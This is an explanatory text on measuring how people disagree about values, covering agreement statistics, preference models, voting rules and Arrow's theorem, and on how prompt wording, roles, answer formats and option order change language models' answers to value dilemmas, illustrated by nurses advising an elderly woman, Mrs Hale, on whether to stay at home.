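Now suppose the next 100 cases describe people who have fallen only once, and both nurses tell nearly everyone to stay.

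| | Lewis: stay | Lewis: move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana: stay | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| Dana: move | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

Raw agreement rises to 90%, but chance agreement is now 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 88.72%. Kappa falls to (0.9000 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.11.

Real data can also show high raw agreement but a low kappa. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, compared two programs that flag controversial questions before they reach a chatbot. Out of 7,795 questions, both programs flagged 64 and neither flagged 6,720, so they agreed 87% of the time. But one flagged 1,052 questions and the other only 87, and kappa was 0.094.

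Kraus and Kroll advise researchers to use chance-corrected scores instead of percentages, but for value conflicts an evaluator should report both. If Dana and Lewis tell nearly everyone to stay because they both care a great deal about independence, they agree about values, but kappa corrects for that shared tendency as if it were chance. The low kappa shows only that they choose different patients as the exceptions.

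Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to a larger panel, provided every case gets the same number of answers. Raw agreement is then the share of pairs of people who give the same answer. When three nurses are unanimous, all three pairs match, and when they split two to one, only one pair does. If they are unanimous on half of the cases and split on the rest, their raw agreement is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 67%. If "stay" and "move" are equally common overall, their kappa is 0.33.

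Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha also comes to 0.36 for Dana and Lewis's first 100 cases. It is more flexible than kappa because it allows for panel members who answer different cases. On a rating scale, it can also count "definitely stay" against "probably stay" as a smaller disagreement than "definitely stay" against "definitely move".

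These coefficients describe a whole set of cases. Researchers often use entropy to measure how divided a panel is on a single case. For each answer, they multiply the share of people who gave it by the base-2 logarithm of that share, then add the results and drop the minus sign. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when a panel splits evenly between two answers. It was 0.88 when 70% of the nurses told Mrs Hale to stay and 0.99 when 45% did.

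Entropy ignores how far apart the answers are, so it suits choices better than ratings. If half a panel rates a reply 50 out of 100 and the other half rates it 60, the entropy is 1, the same as if the ratings were 0 and 100. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) uses variance for ratings. The variance is 25 in the first case and 2,500 in the second.

### Why published figures differ

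Two studies of moral judgement report very different levels of agreement between annotators. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026), three annotators chose between two actions in 100 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a teacher who sees a close friend bullying students should report it or stay silent. Fleiss' kappa was 0.32, and rose to 0.36 when the annotators chose again after reading a bad consequence of each action. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), kappa was 0.755 on 500 items, each judged by three annotators from a pool of five.

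Raw agreement between pairs of annotators was about 66% on the everyday dilemmas and 88% on the 500 items. With three people and two possible answers, this means all three agreed on about half of the dilemmas and about four fifths of the items.

The main reason is probably the choice of cases. Machidon and colleagues kept short, clear items from an existing benchmark, many of which involved judging a single thing, such as whether an action was wrong or an excuse was reasonable. In the everyday dilemmas, people had to choose between two actions that each had a downside. The same three annotators in that study were able to agree closely on which action was better for the person described, with a kappa of 0.92 on the same 100 dilemmas.

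Agreement also depends on what people are asked to judge. When Machidon's annotators judged an action wrong, they chose their reasons from a list of ten principles, including harm, honesty and justice. The average overlap between two people's reasons was 0.42, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical lists).

An evaluator can raise kappa by adding easy cases, without changing anyone's mind. Suppose Dana and Lewis answer another 100 easy cases, and both say "stay" in the same 50 and "move" in the other 50. Across all 200 cases, their raw agreement is 84% and their kappa is 0.68, up from 0.36. Kappa therefore measures how much particular people agree on particular cases, and it can't show how much people in general agree about morality. VALUEPRISM's rules exclude cases with a clearly better option, so its physicians' agreement would probably be higher on a random sample of clinical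 decisions.

### Four sources of disagreement

We can't tell from a kappa of 0.36 why Dana and Lewis disagree. One of them may have answered carelessly, they may have understood the case differently, they may hold different beliefs about the facts, or they may give autonomy and wellbeing different weights. Only the last of these is a disagreement about values, so an evaluator should check for the other three before drawing conclusions about values.

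*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, distinguishes random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn.

#### Careless answers

Attention checks are questions that anyone who reads them carefully should get right. Some of the cases that VALUEPRISM's rules reject would work well as attention checks. In one, Mrs Hale could either have the grab rails she asked for or move against her will to a home where people fall more often. A respondent who says she should move probably wasn't reading.

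Removing careless respondents may leave most of the disagreement in place. Kraus and Kroll asked 86 people whether various questions called for a subjective or value-based answer, and dropped the six who failed an attention check. Alpha among the other 80 was still only 0.21. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions on which their two programs disagreed, so this low figure, too, partly reflects the selection.

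Feedback data used to train chatbots contain many choices that look careless. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge which of two responses better followed each of 21 principles. They looked at pairs where at least one principle favoured one response and none favoured the other. Human annotators chose the unfavoured response 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in another.

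Not all of those choices were mistakes. The annotators may have cared about something missing from the 21 principles, or disagreed with GPT-4o about which response followed a principle better. When GPT-4o chose between the responses, it went against the principles less than 1% of the time, but it had also judged which response the principles favoured.

#### Unclear cases

If a case says only that Mrs Hale "fell twice last winter", Dana may imagine two stumbles on the carpet while Lewis imagines a broken hip. To test whether such differences add to the disagreement, the evaluator can reword the case to state what happened, give the new version to a random half of the panel, and see whether that half agrees more than the other.

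The added detail could also make the decision easier. If the new version says that Mrs Hale only bruised her knee, more nurses will tell her to stay, and agreement will rise for that reason alone. A third version in which she broke her hip helps separate the two explanations. If agreement is higher in both detailed versions than in the vague one, the vagueness probably caused some of the disagreement.

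People can also see different values in the same words. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) describes two annotators who read an argument that a multi-party political system would bring in fresh ideas. One linked it to equal opportunities, and the other to achievement and personal security. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating the question would not expose this kind of difference, because each person may apply their own reading consistently. Among other methods, they recommend interviewing people about how they understand the question.

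#### Different beliefs about the facts

Suppose a third nurse, Priya, has the same weights as Lewis. Lewis thinks that staying at home would lower Mrs Hale's wellbeing by 1 unit, and he tells her to stay. Priya has seen several patients die after a fall and thinks the loss would be 2 units, which is enough for her to say "move", as Lewis did after Mrs Hale's night on the floor. An evaluator who assigned the same value-difference scores to both nurses would wrongly conclude that Priya cares more about wellbeing.

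The evaluator can detect this by asking each nurse how likely Mrs Hale is to have a serious fall within a year, at home and in the care home. If nurses who expect more falls more often say "move", beliefs explain part of the disagreement. The evaluator can then estimate weights using each nurse's beliefs, or state the risk in the case and ask again.

Telling people the consequences made little difference to how much they agreed in the study by Shafiei and colleagues. Kappa rose by only 0.04, which could be chance with 100 dilemmas. This suggests that most of the disagreement was not about what would happen, but the test was weak. The annotators had already chosen once and may have wanted to be consistent, and they couldn't tell from a story about one bad outcome how likely that outcome was.

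#### Different weights

To test whether people weigh values differently, an evaluator fits a separate set of weights to each person's answers and uses it to predict that person's answers to new cases. If the separate weights predict better than one set fitted to the whole panel, people differ in a lasting way. The cases must be new because separate weights always fit the old answers at least as well as shared weights do.

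Some lasting differences between people have nothing to do with how they trade off values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated AI responses about mental health. One expert gave a higher score than another in 52% of comparisons and a lower score in 15%. Random errors would have gone in both directions about equally often, so the two experts applied different standards. But the harsher one also gave 92% of responses the same score for how well they set boundaries. A person who scores everything harshly can still rank the responses much as a lenient colleague does.

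An evaluator should therefore allow for each person's general tendency as well as the weights they give to values. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of error: the difficulty of the item, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and passing conditions such as fatigue. Telling the last two apart requires retesting the same people.

### Noise and lasting differences in one dataset

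Disagreement is common in the ratings that AI companies collect. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators clearly preferred different responses in 24% of the comparisons in one widely used dataset. To find out how much of this disagreement is noise, researchers need the same people to rate many items.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They deliberately included many borderline requests. They also collected each person's demographic details and questionnaire scores on values, empathy and similar traits.

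The content of the request, such as a risk to children, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the researchers included combined effects of traits. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while men and people with more education or more liberal politics tended to give lower ones. Some traits also changed how much a particular danger affected the rating. For example, political affiliation was related to how much a risk to children raised it.

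Individuals may still differ considerably despite the 2.3% figure. Two liberal men with the same education, for example, can have quite different views about harm, and a list of traits would miss that. Li and colleagues found that AI safety models predicted ratings better when adapted to individual raters, which would be unlikely if the differences between people were only noise.

Nobody rated the same request twice, so the rest of the variation combines personal views with noise. Ghafouri and colleagues estimated the noise in the same dataset using three pairs of requests that had the same meaning but different wording. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

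Most people were therefore fairly consistent, but enough were inconsistent to affect the results. Raters in the more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of the 13-point gap may be an artefact, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Personal traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so an evaluator could not have avoided it by recruiting people with different traits.

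A person's answers can follow a stable pattern even when each one is noisy. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) tested whether a program could identify annotators from their answers and written explanations in a language task. The program identified the right annotator 57.3% of the time from one annotation and 96.4% of the time from the average of fifty.

### Models that let weights differ

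The logit model fitted to the nurses used the same autonomy weight and the same wellbeing weight for every nurse. When the checks suggest that people really weigh values differently, the evaluator needs a model that lets the weights differ between people. There are three common kinds of such model.

A model with person-level weights uses the same logit equation but estimates separate weights for each person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses such a model for choices between chatbot responses. The model assumes nothing about how weights are spread across the panel, but each person must answer many cases. This conflicts with some standard advice, such as the recommendation in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) that researchers on a limited budget recruit more raters and give each one fewer items. That is sensible for comparing groups,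 but it leaves too few answers per person to estimate individual weights.

A latent class model assumes that the panel contains a few groups, each with its own weights, and that nobody knows in advance who belongs to which group. The software starts with a guess at each group's weights. It calculates how probable each person's answers would be under each group's weights, and from that how likely the person is to belong to each group. It then re-estimates the weights, counting each person towards a group in proportion to that likelihood, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

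The evaluator has to choose the number of classes. In *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025), a study of travel choices, adding a third class improved the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, from −914 to −848. An extra class nearly always improves the fit, so researchers also use measures that penalise complexity, or test the model on new answers.

*MiCRo* (2025), which applies the idea to feedback on chatbots, assigns each judgement to a class. An evaluator who wants to find camps of people should instead assign each person to one class, because otherwise Dana could belong to one camp for one case and to another for the next.

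Mixed logit assumes that each person's weights come from a continuous distribution, often a bell curve, and the software estimates its mean and variance. As *MixDPO* (2026) explains, the mean describes the typical preference and the variance shows how much people differ. If the variance is zero, the model becomes the ordinary logit. The software can also estimate one person's weights by combining their answers with the distribution for the panel, so someone who has answered only a few cases gets an estimate close to the average.

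#### Two camps

Suppose a panel of 100 people contains two camps. Sixty people put 0.75 of their weight on autonomy and 0.25 on wellbeing, and forty do the opposite. The mean weight on autonomy is

0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.55

Nobody on the panel holds that weight. The table shows what each camp and someone with the mean weights would advise in three versions of Mrs Hale's case if everyone followed their weights exactly.

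| Autonomy gained by staying | Wellbeing lost by staying | Sixty people | Forty people | Mean weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | +1.25, stay | −0.25, move | +0.65, stay |
| 1 | 1 | +0.50, stay | −0.50, move | +0.10, stay |
| 1 | 2 | +0.25, stay | −1.25, move | −0.35, move |

In the last version, the mean weights recommend moving although 60 of the 100 people would tell Mrs Hale to stay.

Fitting one logit model to everyone's answers gives wellbeing a negative weight, even though every member of the panel gives it a positive one. The panel splits 60 to 40 in all three versions, whatever is at stake, and the best-fitting weights are about 0.15 for autonomy and −0.15 for wellbeing. Taken literally, the negative weight would mean that the panel wanted Mrs Hale to come to harm.

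Agreement coefficients don't reveal the camps either. Fleiss' kappa for these answers is about zero, and the entropy of each case is 0.97 bits. A hundred people with no settled view who each said "stay" at random 60% of the time would produce nearly the same figures. The evaluator can tell the two panels apart only by following individuals from case to case. In the two-camp panel, any two people either always agree or always disagree, and everyone would give the same answers on a retest.

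A latent class model with two classes would find the camps and their sizes. It would not recover the exact weights from these three cases, because each person gives the same answer in all three. The evaluator would need cases in which staying reduces wellbeing by more than three times as much as it increases autonomy, because the sixty would start to say "move" only in those cases.

Mixed logit can mislead here if the evaluator assumes that people's weights follow a bell curve. A bell curve with the same mean and spread as this panel would place about 46% of people between 0.40 and 0.70, where the panel has nobody. The economists Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train proved in 2000 that mixed logit can in principle approximate almost any pattern of choices, but the evaluator has to allow a distribution with more than one peak. A simple precaution is to plot each person's estimated weights before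 choosing the model.

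## Turning many people's answers into a reference standard

No one on the two-camp panel held its mean weights, and in one case those weights led to advice that most of the panel would have rejected. An evaluator still has to reduce the panel's answers to something a model can be compared with, and every way of doing so loses part of what people said. The table lists the main ways to summarize the hundred nurses' answers.

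| Reference standard | What it keeps | What it discards | A claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | Which option more people chose in each case | The size of the majority | The assistant gives the advice most nurses would give. |
| Average weights | The panel's overall exchange rate | How far individuals depart from it | The assistant trades autonomy for wellbeing at about the panel's rate. |
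| Full distribution | How the panel split on each case | Who gave which answers across cases | The assistant's answers divide as the nurses' do. |
| Range of individual weights | How far people's priorities differ | How the panel answered any particular case | The assistant's priorities are within the range found among nurses. |
| Separate standards for groups | Differences between groups | Differences within each group | The assistant matches nurses better than it matches patients. |
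| Answer reached by discussion or adjudication | The conclusion, and the reasons if someone records them | The disagreement people started with | The assistant agrees with what this panel concluded. |

A panel's majority can differ from the majority of the group it represents. If 55% of all nurses would tell Mrs Hale to move in the harsher case, a panel of 25 would have a majority for staying about three times in ten. An evaluator using one of those panels would mark the assistant wrong for agreeing with most nurses. Near-even cases should therefore count for little in a score based on majorities.

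When an evaluator averages people's weights, the result depends on how the weights are expressed. Dana would give up 1.5 units of wellbeing for a unit of autonomy, and Lewis would give up two thirds of a unit. The mean is 1.08, so the pair seem to favour autonomy slightly. But if the evaluator instead uses the units of autonomy each would give up for a unit of wellbeing, Dana's rate is two thirds and Lewis's is 1.5. The mean is again 1.08, and the pair now seem to favour wellbeing. Converting each nurse's weights to shares before averaging (60/40 for Dana and 40/60 for Lewis, with autonomy first) removes the contradiction and gives an even split.

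The full distribution of people's answers is the best record of a single case, since an evaluator can work out the majority answer from it but not the reverse. An assistant that copied this distribution would give people in identical positions different advice at random, so whether it should do so is a separate question.

A model easily falls within the range of individual weights if the panel members disagree widely. Poor estimates have the same effect, because errors make the range look wider than it is. Chandak and colleagues use a reference range for their physicians. Anyone who builds such a range should first estimate how much of the spread comes from estimation error.

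When values differ between places, it makes sense to use a separate standard for each place. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes Kohane's plan to compare models' decisions with those of communities in rural India and in Chinese and American cities. He thinks developers can and should adjust models to reflect such differences.

Discussion can correct mistakes. If Lewis learns from Dana that the care home has no nurse at night, he may change his answer without changing his values. But a junior nurse may also defer to a consultant, and the evaluator can't tell from the agreed answer which happened. The evaluator should therefore collect private answers before and after the discussion. Under adjudication, one senior person settles the disputed cases, so that person's values determine the answers where values matter most. Dropping the disputed cases is worse, because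 it removes the value conflicts. CoVal's core criteria lose much of the conflict in a similar way.

### Majorities that contradict one another

Suppose that in the harsher case Mrs Hale could also move in with her daughter. Three nurses rank her options.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Stay at home | Daughter's house | Care home |
| Lewis | Daughter's house | Care home | Stay at home |
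| Priya | Care home | Stay at home | Daughter's house |

Dana and Priya prefer home to the daughter's house, Dana and Lewis prefer the daughter's house to the care home, and Lewis and Priya prefer the care home to home. Each nurse's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Felsenthal (2010) observes that this paradox affects every known voting procedure.

So the evaluator has no majority answer to use, and asking the nurses in stages only hides the problem, because the order of the questions then decides what counts as their view. If they first choose between home and the daughter's house, and then between the winner and the care home, the care home wins. If they start with the daughter's house against the care home, home wins, and if they start with the care home against home, the daughter's house wins.

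The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a better rule cannot remove every such difficulty. He considered rules that turn individual rankings into one collective ranking without cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists four conditions that such a rule might be expected to meet. The rule should work for any set of coherent individual rankings. If everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking should put that option higher. No single person should always get their way. The collective order of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Except in the very simplest cases, no rule meets all four conditions.

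An evaluator who chooses a rule therefore also chooses which condition to give up, and people who care about that condition can reasonably object. With only two options, majority voting meets the conditions, so a forced choice between staying and moving avoids the problem within a single case. The problem returns when the evaluator adds a compromise option, ranks several values or compares several chatbot responses. Ratings contain more information than rankings, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but the evaluator then has to assume that Dana's 8 out of 10 means the same as Lewis's.

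Rules can disagree even when there is no cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes an election with good arguments for two different winners. Borda and Condorcet, the founders of voting theory, disagreed in the 18th century about which of the two should win. Condorcet's approach favours an option that beats each of the others head-to-head, while Borda's favours the option with the highest average support against the others.

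### The voting rule inside a fitted model

Developers who train chatbots on human feedback usually pool many people's choices and fit one Bradley–Terry model to them, which gives each response a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when people's preferences differ, this procedure ranks the responses by Borda's rule, even if nobody chose that rule or knew about it.

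In a hypothetical example, 100 people rank Mrs Hale's three options. Sixty put home first, then the daughter's house, then the care home. The other forty put the daughter's house first, then the care home, then home. The table shows how many prefer the option in each row to the option in each column.

| | Over home | Over daughter's house | Over care home | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | – | 60 | 60 | 60 |
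| Daughter's house | 40 | – | 100 | 70 |
| Care home | 40 | 0 | – | 20 |

Home is the first choice of 60 of the 100 people and beats each alternative by 60 to 40. Borda's rule nevertheless picks the daughter's house. Everyone prefers it to the care home, so it averages 70 votes across its two comparisons, while home averages 60.

The fitted model also ranks the daughter's house first. At the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, so a higher average always means a higher score. But one score per option isn't enough to reproduce every comparison. Here the model predicts that 58% of people would choose the daughter's house over home, when 60% would choose home. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly at random, and a separate score for every option, so real systems follow Borda's rule only approximately.

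Nobody ranks the care home first, but it changes the outcome. If the evaluator removes it, home beats the daughter's house by 60 to 40, so the rule fails Arrow's last condition. The rule also rewards dishonesty, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the sixty people who prefer home pretended to like the daughter's house least, its average would drop to 40 and home would win.

The result can also reverse if developers reduce each comparison to its majority answer before fitting the model. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), many developers do this, treating the minority's choices as noise. The model then ranks options by how many head-to-head votes they win, a method called Copeland's rule. Home wins both of its votes, so it comes first.

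Borda's answer isn't obviously worse, since forty people rank home last and nobody ranks the daughter's house last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule favours broadly acceptable options, and that critics think this gives bland responses an unfair advantage over distinctive ones.

The same rule can also neglect a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on university admissions and learns from users who are mostly well-off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives poorer students of advice they badly need. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by average benefit from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't record how strongly people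 prefer one option to another.

They suggest estimating a spread of scores for each response instead of a single score. In one test, they used data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they analysed the two kinds of judgement separately, the responses themselves accounted for 89% and 77% of the estimated variation in scores. When they pooled the data without labelling the kind of judgement, the responses accounted for only 53%. An evaluator can take a low percentage as a sign that a single score is hiding disagreement, but can't tell from it what the disagreement is about.

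Models that score options through weights on values can also contradict a preference that everyone shares. Pooling the two camps gave wellbeing a negative weight, so the model would favour the more dangerous of two otherwise identical options, against the wishes of all 100 people. Adding such cases to the data would probably fix that example. But Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a single set of weights can contradict a unanimous preference even when the data include it, because the same weights must also fit every other comparison.

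### Changing the panel

The choice of people can matter as much as the rule for combining their answers. Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Are We Aligned?*, compared language models with two groups from a 2022 survey about AI ethics: a representative sample of the US population, with 607 valid responses, and 140 people who work on AI. They screened 23 models for consistency and gave detailed results for the eight most consistent. The table shows the range of rank correlations between those eight models and each group.

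| Task | US sample | AI practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the five most important of 12 values | 0.37 to 0.53 | 0.69 to 0.88 |
| Rate values in medicine, banking, marketing and streaming | 0.59 to 0.76 | 0.48 to 0.79 |
| Decide which of two conflicting values comes first | 0.81 to 0.88 | 0.82 to 0.88 |

On the first task, an evaluator who compared the models' answers with the practitioners' would report a strong match, but one who compared them with the public's would report a moderate match that could be due to chance. This is partly because the public ranked performance second, while the eight models left it out of their top five.

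These correlations are imprecise. With 12 values, a measured correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8. All eight models were closer to the practitioners, but Yamani and colleagues compared each with the same two human rankings, so these are not eight independent results. The models also date from 2024.

The last row is the most relevant to value conflicts. The choice of panel hardly mattered in it because the two panels largely agreed. Both put safety ahead of people's autonomy, for example, and so did the models. But the questions covered only five pairs of values, and they asked which value should come first in AI systems for medicine, banking, marketing and streaming, not what to advise a particular person. The two panels might therefore still disagree about Mrs Hale. An evaluator can check for such disagreement by comparing the panels'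 answers before testing any model.

In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kohane (2024) used only his own decisions as the reference standard. Three models decided which of two patients a doctor should see first, and he measured their agreement with him using kappa. He then showed them 81 of his decisions as examples and tested them again. His improvement score adds the change in a model's agreement with him to the change in its agreement with itself over three runs. Finally, he repeated everything after adding a rule to the standard that gave priority to any patient with eye pain.

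| | Original standard: kappa before examples | Original standard: improvement | New standard: kappa before examples | New standard: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.25 | −0.48 |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.41 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

Kohane concludes that small changes in the target preferences led to large shifts in the models' rankings. The ranking by improvement did reverse completely, but the ranking by initial agreement stayed the same, even though every model's agreement fell sharply.

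Claude had matched the original standard perfectly, so its kappa of 0.31 against the new standard is in effect the agreement between Kohane's two standards. If the two possible answers were about equally common, this single new rule changed the correct answer for roughly a third of the pairs. The study used only 20 pairs, and Kohane warns against using his results to rank the models, but they still show how much a model's score can depend on one contestable priority.

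The way developers combine people's ratings affects the models they train, as well as the scores those models get. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. They trained seven models on the ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' responses. Training on five-point ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242. The drop was 0.225 when the same ratings were collapsed to three points, and 0.198 when they were collapsed to two, without the neutral answers.

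The method of handling disagreement among raters made more difference. Keeping every rating gave the same 0.242 reduction in toxicity, and averaging the ratings of each response gave 0.229. The reduction was 0.158 with a majority vote, 0.146 with one person's rating per response, and 0.039 with only the responses on which everyone agreed. By comparison, training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by a further 0.035.

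Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Some of the effect may come from the amount of data, since people disagreed about 85% of the responses, which left a small unanimous set. That can't be the whole explanation, because averaging also leaves one rating per response and worked almost as well as keeping them all. However, the study measured toxicity, and a less toxic model doesn't necessarily match the people who rated it more closely.

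### Choosing the rule openly

Social choice theory studies how groups combine individual preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use it to decide who gives feedback, what kind to collect and how to combine it. The argument is strong because pooling answers already involves a voting rule, and others can criticise that rule only if they know what it is. The theory also shows how each rule can fail, as Borda's rule did when the care home was on the list.

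Social choice theory also offers alternatives. For the three nurses whose preferences formed a cycle, a method called a maximal lottery would choose each option a third of the time, which makes the deadlock visible. The theory can also show what data to collect. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent panel from one divided between strong opposing preferences, but under mild assumptions two comparisons per person can.

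*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* itself raises the concern that inconsistent feedback from diverse people might make a system behave inconsistently. Guarantees proved for a short list of options may also fail for a chatbot, which can produce endless different responses and learns from a small sample of them. And a voting rule can't determine whether nurses, older people or their families should vote on Mrs Hale's case. These are good reasons to expect less from social choice theory but not to ignore it, since a developer who ignores it still ends up using some rule and some panel.

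Another proposal is to report several standards side by side. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* introduces a paper led by Kohane that recommends labels for medical AI tools, showing, for example, whether a tool tends to favour saving money or patients' autonomy. Evaluators would test each tool on a library of value conflicts that clinicians, patients, insurers and other groups had also answered, and the label would show how closely the tool's answers matched each group's. A hospital might learn that an assistant's answers match those of most insurers but not those of most patients, which a single score would hide.

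The immediate objection is a lack of data. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) notes that no empirical data existed to fill in such labels. VALUEPRISM now provides some for physicians, but its panel had only 25 members and included no patients or insurers.

Labels by group could also suggest that each group has a single view. Ali and colleagues found that people often disagreed about toxicity within every group they studied, including women, men, liberals and conservatives (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44). Clinicians split 53 to 47 on one case in the paper on labels, about feeding a young woman with anorexia against her will. If a label reported only agreement with "most clinicians", almost half of them would count as wrong. Someone also has to decide which groups appear, and the tool's developer has an interest in that decision.

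Reporting each group's split next to its majority would partly solve this problem. For Mrs Hale's assistant, an evaluator could publish how nurses, older people and relatives answered every case, along with each group's weights and the spread of individual weights. If the evaluator also links each person's answers with an anonymous code, anyone who objects to the rule for combining answers can apply another one and see whether the assistant's result changes. Mrs Hale's own wishes may still differ from those of most people her age, so the assistant has to ask her.

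## Putting the dilemmas to the model

After the panel has answered the cases, an evaluator puts the same cases to the assistant. The evaluator can repeat each case thousands of times, with any instruction and in any format. Each of these choices can change the answers, so two evaluators testing the same assistant could reach opposite conclusions about how it weighs Mrs Hale's autonomy.

### The instruction and the role

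A deployed assistant usually works under a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from its developer that users don't see. An evaluator who leaves it out is testing a different setup from the one Mrs Hale would use.

Even moving an instruction within the prompt can change a model's answer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models had to blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one. For 100 of the posts, moving identical instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5% of the verdicts (11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for GPT-4.1). Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of the verdicts.

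Some of this is ordinary variation, since the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of posts over three identical runs. The figures would also be lower for typical posts, because about half of the 100 posts had verdicts that blamed everyone or no one, which are the least stable. But *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), which tested 14 models on 27 dilemmas, similarly found that the prompt and the demand for an explanation often influenced answers more than the model's architecture did.

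Assigning a model a role changes its answers in a predictable direction. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on dilemmas such as whether a government should monitor everyone's data to prevent terrorism. Each model answered with no role, as a character on one side (such as a security official), and as a character on the other (such as a civil-rights activist). GPT-4o then scored how strongly each answer expressed the values in conflict. In 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the score was highest for the character who favoured the value, lowest for the opponent, and in between with no role. If an evaluator begins with "You are an experienced nurse", the answers will partly reflect how the model portrays a nurse, so that role belongs in the test only if the deployed assistant has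 it too.

Urgent language may also favour safety. When Zhang and colleagues told ten models that any delay would mean total failure and forbade compromise, all ten gave security more priority. The prompt combined urgency with a forced choice, so either could be responsible. Mrs Hale's case also has a deadline, because the care home will give her room away on Friday. An evaluator could test the deadline's effect by giving her another month in some versions.

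### Forced choice or free text

A forced choice produces a clear verdict, but someone asking a model for advice would type a question and get several paragraphs back. To compare the two, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models the posts with no instructions and had another language model sort the replies into verdicts. The verdicts differed from the forced-choice ones 55% of the time. About 21% of the replies reached no verdict, and the share blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% under forced choice to 9.2%. The models mostly offered sympathy and practical advice instead.

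Sorting errors account for some of the 55%. When two people sorted 100 of the free replies, including many ambiguous ones, they chose the same verdict only 66% of the time. They agreed 89% of the time on whether a reply blamed the narrator, so the drop in blame is more trustworthy than the overall figure.

An assistant that picks "stay" in a forced choice might tell Mrs Hale in conversation that only she can decide. The forced choice is better for estimating how much weight the assistant gives each value, and the free reply shows how often it makes a recommendation. Comparing the assistant's free replies with the nurses' forced choices would confuse a difference in format with a difference in values, so a few nurses should write free replies too.

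The length of a reply may also affect the values it appears to express. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* compared short decisions on everyday dilemmas with longer replies containing 5, 10 or 20 arguments, using five families of small open models. The value rankings from the short and long replies were only weakly correlated. However, the paper inferred the short-reply rankings from the option chosen and the long-reply rankings from the order of the arguments, so this difference in method may explain part of the mismatch. Rankings from 10 and 20 arguments, which used the same method, agreed more closely.

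### Order and labels

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated Takemoto's self-driving-car test on a small Llama 2 model from 2023. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" almost entirely reversed the model's apparent preferences. With the letter labels, it nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. Newer models are still sensitive to the order of options, as the coherence test described below shows.

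Balancing the order of the options is necessary, but it can hide a bias toward one position. If "stay" comes first in half of the prompts, an assistant that always picks the first option will recommend staying half the time, and its answers will look like those of an evenly divided panel. The evaluator should record the order with every answer and compare the results from the two orders before combining them.

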